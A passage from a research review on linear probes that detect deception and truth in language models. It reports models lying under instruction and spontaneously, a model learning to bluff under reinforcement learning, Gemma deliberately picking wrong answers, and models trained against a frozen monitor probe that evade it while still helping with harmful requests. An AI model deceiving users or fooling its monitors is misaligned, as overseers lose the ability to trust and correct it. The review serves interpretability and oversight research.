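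The error formula for transfer, Φ(−‖u₂‖α/2σ), allows this asymmetry because the gap between honest and deceptive replies differs between the two kinds of lie, even though the cosine is the same in both directions. Instructed lies were so far from honest replies that a probe trained on them made no errors. If that gap were eight times the spread of the scores, a cosine of 0.5 would give only about 2% errors. For spontaneous lies, 93% accuracy implies a gap of about three times the spread, and the formula then predicts 23% errors. The actual error rate was 11%, but the comparison is rough because that probe was trained on a different token.

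Recognising the *kind* of lie transferred badly. A classifier trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications as fabrications.

### Does the model's output depend on these directions?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also added the directions to the model's activations. A second language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how much it fabricated. On the spontaneous scenarios, the average rating rose from 6 to 85 with the instructed direction and to 46 with the spontaneous one.

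The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt. A probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.60 there, compared with 0.98 on the tokens of the reply. This need not contradict the ansatz, because a direction can strongly affect the output at a token where honest and deceptive runs don't yet differ along it, while a probe can detect deception only where they do.

Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama in 27 scenarios with an incentive to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding the persona direction cut the average disclosure rate from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may reduce disclosure by changing the style of the replies.

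A probe sometimes detects only the answer the model is about to give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), models judged statements as "True" or "False" after an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, best at around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output depends on that answer, but the answer corresponds to s and doesn't identify the lie, since a model can say "False" honestly about a false statement or deceptively about a true one.

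These experiments show that changing a direction changes the model's output. They don't compare sensitivity with the weights, so the ansatz remains untested for deception.

### Why honest labels are hard to get

All these scores depend on labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception they can label confidently. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene. When the researchers asked several models whether such prompts would occur in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini may have been treating the exchange as fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

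A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If Gemini believed the prompt, its false statement was a mistake rather than a lie.

In an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user claimed to need the right answer to build a bioweapon, and Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong one. It then frequently explained that it had done so on purpose, which suggests that these answers were not attempts to mislead the user.

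Wrong labels distort probe scores in both directions. If a fifth of the examples labelled deceptive were really honest, a perfect probe would reach only 0.90 AUC. A probe that detects role-play could get a perfect score on a dataset where all the lies are role-play.

Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't remove the difficulty, because such models often don't hold the belief they are supposed to deny, as Cooney and colleagues found in work cited by Al Zami and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues then made models whose beliefs they had verified. Detectors that use activations did much worse on these models, but a language model that read the lying model's written reasoning still did well. Written reasoning is also a good source of labels, but only for lies that the model plans in writing.

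### The timing predictions are untested

No published study appears to have followed a deception probe across a model's training checkpoints. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls for research that tracks how deceptive behaviour develops during training. Until someone also tracks activations this way, there will be no direct evidence for or against the predictions about *when* deception becomes readable.

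The closest experiment concerns the last stage of training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a three-billion-parameter model that had to decide whether a conclusion follows from given rules. Answering "derivable" without a proof, which was a bluff, always earned a reward of b. Answering "underivable" earned r only if the model also gave a justification that a checker accepted. If the model succeeds with probability p, honesty earns pr on average. The paper's theory predicts, roughly, that training makes the model bluff when pr is less than b. The model started with p = 0.77, so when b and r were equal, bluffing earned more on average.

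No run with pr above b ended in bluffing, and most runs with pr well below b did. On the easier version of the task, a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still identify which conclusions were derivable after the model had stopped saying which were. The model kept the information needed for an honest answer even as its answers changed, which fits the idea that a lie is built on a belief that comes first. But the probe was for truth rather than deception, the model was small, and the result comes from one artificial task. Rewarding a false answer also doesn't give the model an aim to mislead anyone.

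A direct test would need separate probes for belief, assertion, aim and deception at every checkpoint. Early checkpoints cannot follow an instruction to lie, so the test would have to use stories about other people's lies, with the same sentence honest in one story and deceptive in another. It could include the model's own lies only during post-training, where comparing honest and deceptive uses of the same reply, such as "I do not know the answer", would keep the probe from relying on wording.

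## Can a readable concept become unreadable again?

Suppose a truth probe used to work well on a model, but more training or an unusual conversation has reduced its accuracy to chance. This could happen in three ways. The truth direction may have *moved*, so that a probe with different weights would work as well as the old one did. It may have *split*, so that statements about cities and about medicine, which used to share a direction, now need separate ones. Or the information may be *lost*, so that no linear probe can read it any more.

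Researchers can tell these apart by training new probes in the new setting and testing them across contexts.

| What happened | Old probe | New probe, tested on the context it was trained on | New probe, tested on another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Fails | Works | Works |
| Split | Fails in at least one context | Works | Fails |
| Lost | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Neither of the last two results is conclusive. A split needs to be confirmed with a probe trained on all the contexts together, and a new probe may fail just because it was trained on too few labels. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the AUC stays the same and a new cut-off is enough to fix the old probe.

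Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran such a test on finished models, using probes for whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They trained the probes on single questions and applied them to dialogues in which the user reveals the information bit by bit. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the probes' AUC on the dialogues was only 0.20 to 0.55. New probes trained on dialogues reached about 0.93, and the dialogue direction was 57° to 81° away from the single-question directions. The new probes may have detected wording rather than a split in the concept, because a classifier that saw only the words of the user's messages did as well.

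### What post-training does to existing directions

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other, using d′, which measures the gap between two classes in units of their spread. (A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.)

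The probes lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth on the tokens of the text. They lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the top third of the layers on the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. New probes still worked on that token, so the direction had mostly moved. But in four of the six model families, the new probes worked less well than on the base model for at least one kind of text, by up to 0.9, so some information had become harder to read there.

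Post-training can also repair a split, so that a probe trained on one kind of statement works better on another. In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock trained a truth probe on simple statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. The results correspond to AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16, which means the probe usually scored false negated statements above true ones. After the models were trained on example conversations, the same test gave about 0.69 and 0.98. Probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly before and after this training, so the truth of these statements was already readable in the base models.

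Some fine-tuning rotates the truth direction a long way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the cosine between the truth probes before and after this fine-tuning was about 0.58, an angle of 55°, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

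### Factual answers can change sides during a conversation

A model's activations can also change without any training, because they depend on all the text that came before. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in January 2026, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, followed each one with both possible answers in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For any set of questions, they then computed

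margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)].

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher on average, and a negative one means the reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges, the margin was negative even for science questions the probe had not seen. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way, and both results held in Qwen3 14B. But such a probe may detect only which answer the model is supposed to give. For the main experiments, they therefore included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data, still labelled by what is true.

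The new probe worked under that instruction but failed in other conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

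Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. The researchers simply replayed existing scripts as though it had. They also tried several variations.

| Variation | Margin for questions about the topic |
|---|---|
| Gemma writes its own replies about consciousness | Becomes negative, much as with the script |
| Two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious | Swings back and forth with the speaker |
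| The model writes a science-fiction story on request | Changes much less |
| After the chakra script, the model criticises its earlier replies | Recovers partly, but not to a positive value |

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. In the largest model, it appeared in most of the layers where the probe could read factual answers.

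These conversations involved no training, so the weights did not change, and the original activations return if a user deletes the conversation and asks the same question again. When the margin is strongly negative, the activations still contain information about which answer is factual, since reversing the probe's sign would rank the answers correctly on average. The change is best described as a split, because generic questions and questions about the topic no longer share a direction.

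However, the probe could be detecting what the model's character would say, in which case truth itself may not have split. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing truth and deception probes they tested failed on these answers. Further tests showed that many of the probes responded to whether a reply followed instructions, or to how likely it was. The researchers then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including cases where the true answer broke an instruction. This probe separated true from false answers best overall, so the information was still linearly readable during role-play.

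Sturgeon and colleagues also found that truth can stay readable in this way. When they prompted Llama 3.3 to play historical figures such as Darwin, its statements changed, but a truth probe's readings changed little. They trained their probe on plain statements rather than answers to questions, which may explain why their result differs from Gemma's. Their prompts may also have drawn the model less deeply into a role than a long conversation does.

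Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic, so their results don't show how often directions flip in ordinary use. They also found that steering can become unreliable. In an empty context, steering along one direction made Gemma answer "yes" to chakra questions more often, but after the chakra conversation, the same steering made it answer "yes" less often. In the consciousness conversation, the effect of steering stayed much the same.

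### Training a model against its own monitor

Developers could reward a model during training for activations that a probe scores as harmless or honest. Earlier studies found that training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests whether updating the probe during training prevents this.

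The harm experiments used Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. At each training step, the model answered a few prompts, and a probe assigned each answer token a score z, with positive values indicating harm. The training loss was the average of max(0, 1 + z) over these tokens, plus a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. The probe was either kept frozen or trained further after every step on the same labelled texts, using the model's new activations.

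The table shows the results for a single linear probe. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model helps with harmful requests. The AUC is for a probe trained from scratch after the fine-tuning and tested on other texts from the same source.

| Model | Measure | Before | Frozen probe | Updated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harm score | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | AUC of a new probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
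| Llama 3 8B | Harm score | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | AUC of a new probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero, but the model still helped with many harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together, which moved the harmful ones to the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary but kept the two groups separate. When the probe was updated during training, its weights turned by up to about 90°, and the model's behaviour changed much more. Training a new probe from scratch at every step had a similar effect.

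The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The deception probe was trained on lies told on instruction. The share of honest answers on MASK rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with a set of them. After the model was trained with one probe, a new probe for instructed lies reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, new probes reached only 0.72 after training, but they had reached only 0.73 before it.

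So harm and dishonesty stayed about as readable as before, although the original probe was no longer reliable. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had already found in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that retraining probes after such fine-tuning restores high detection accuracy.

But a high AUC on a fixed set of texts mainly shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it reads them. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch harm in replies the model writes itself. In one harmless reply, which reinterpreted a request about a bomb as a request for a dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may respond partly to alarming words. Training also lasted at most 50 steps, and much longer training could give a different result.

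The improvement in behaviour also has limits. The models trained against updated harm probes almost never refused outright. Instead, they often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid the improvement in Llama. The harm score of the version trained against a set of nonlinear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of the original Llama, which had ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

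### Which of these changes does the theory anticipate?

If the data and the objective stay fixed, the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved does not lose a concept it has learned. The concept's mode grows to its final size and stays there, and its direction in the hidden layer does not change. The concept's representation can still become less consistent across contexts, because the abstraction score can rise above its final value and then fall, as Yang and colleagues prove. Weight decay can also slowly remove an unneeded direction from a layer.

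Post-training changes both the data and the objective, but the same equation applies if one restarts it with new values. Suppose a mode has reached size 1, and the new data still contain the distinction but it no longer helps to predict anything. Then s = 0, and the equation becomes

da/dt = −2a²/τ, so a = 1/(1 + 2t/τ).

The distance between the two classes in the hidden layer is √a. It falls to about a third of its original value after 4.5τ, but to a tenth only after about 50τ. The decline slows because the gradient on each layer depends on the other layer's weights, and both layers' weights are shrinking. So a concept that has become useless should fade gradually, and a probe may be able to read it for a long time.

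Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, extend the linear model to layers that represent more features than they have dimensions. Each feature i has a vector φᵢ, and a readout w turns the activation into a prediction ŷ. When training switches to a new task with target y, one step changes the vector on average by

Δφᵢ = −η · average of [fᵢ (ŷ − y)] · w,

where fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present and η is the learning rate. If the feature never occurs in the new data, fᵢ is always 0 and its vector stays where it is. If it occurs together with errors, its vector moves along w. The old readout may then fail, but a new one can recover the feature as long as the feature remains distinct from the others.

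To measure how distinct a feature is, they use its *allocated capacity*,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

A feature's capacity is 1 if its vector φᵢ is perpendicular to all the other feature vectors. If there are two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, each has a capacity of 0.74, and if φᵢ then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41. A probe can adjust its weights to cancel a few overlapping features, but not all of them if there are more features than dimensions. A concept can then become unreadable if its vector shrinks or overlaps with others.

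They also trained a small image model on five tasks in turn and used a crosscoder to follow its features. When they rebuilt the readouts from the features' new vectors, accuracy recovered on the first task but hardly at all on most of the others. This suggests that the features had faded rather than just moved. The experiment was small, and a crosscoder only approximates a model's features.

These models describe changes in weights, so they don't predict what a conversation does to activations. A conversation can be treated as another context, for which the abstraction score may be low or negative, but the theory does not predict which conversations will have such scores. The closest account comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, whose model becomes less confident of the correct answer after false statements earlier in the text. That could weaken a truth signal, but it does not explain why the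 signal would reverse.

Training against a probe also falls outside these theories, because the objective depends on the activations. For a frozen linear probe, one can still work out the first step. For every token that still incurs a loss, the gradient of max(0, 1 + z) with respect to the activation is the probe's weight vector. Training therefore pushes all these activations in the same direction, which fits the shift that the experiments found. When the probe is updated after every step, the objective keeps changing, and the solutions for a fixed objective no longer apply.
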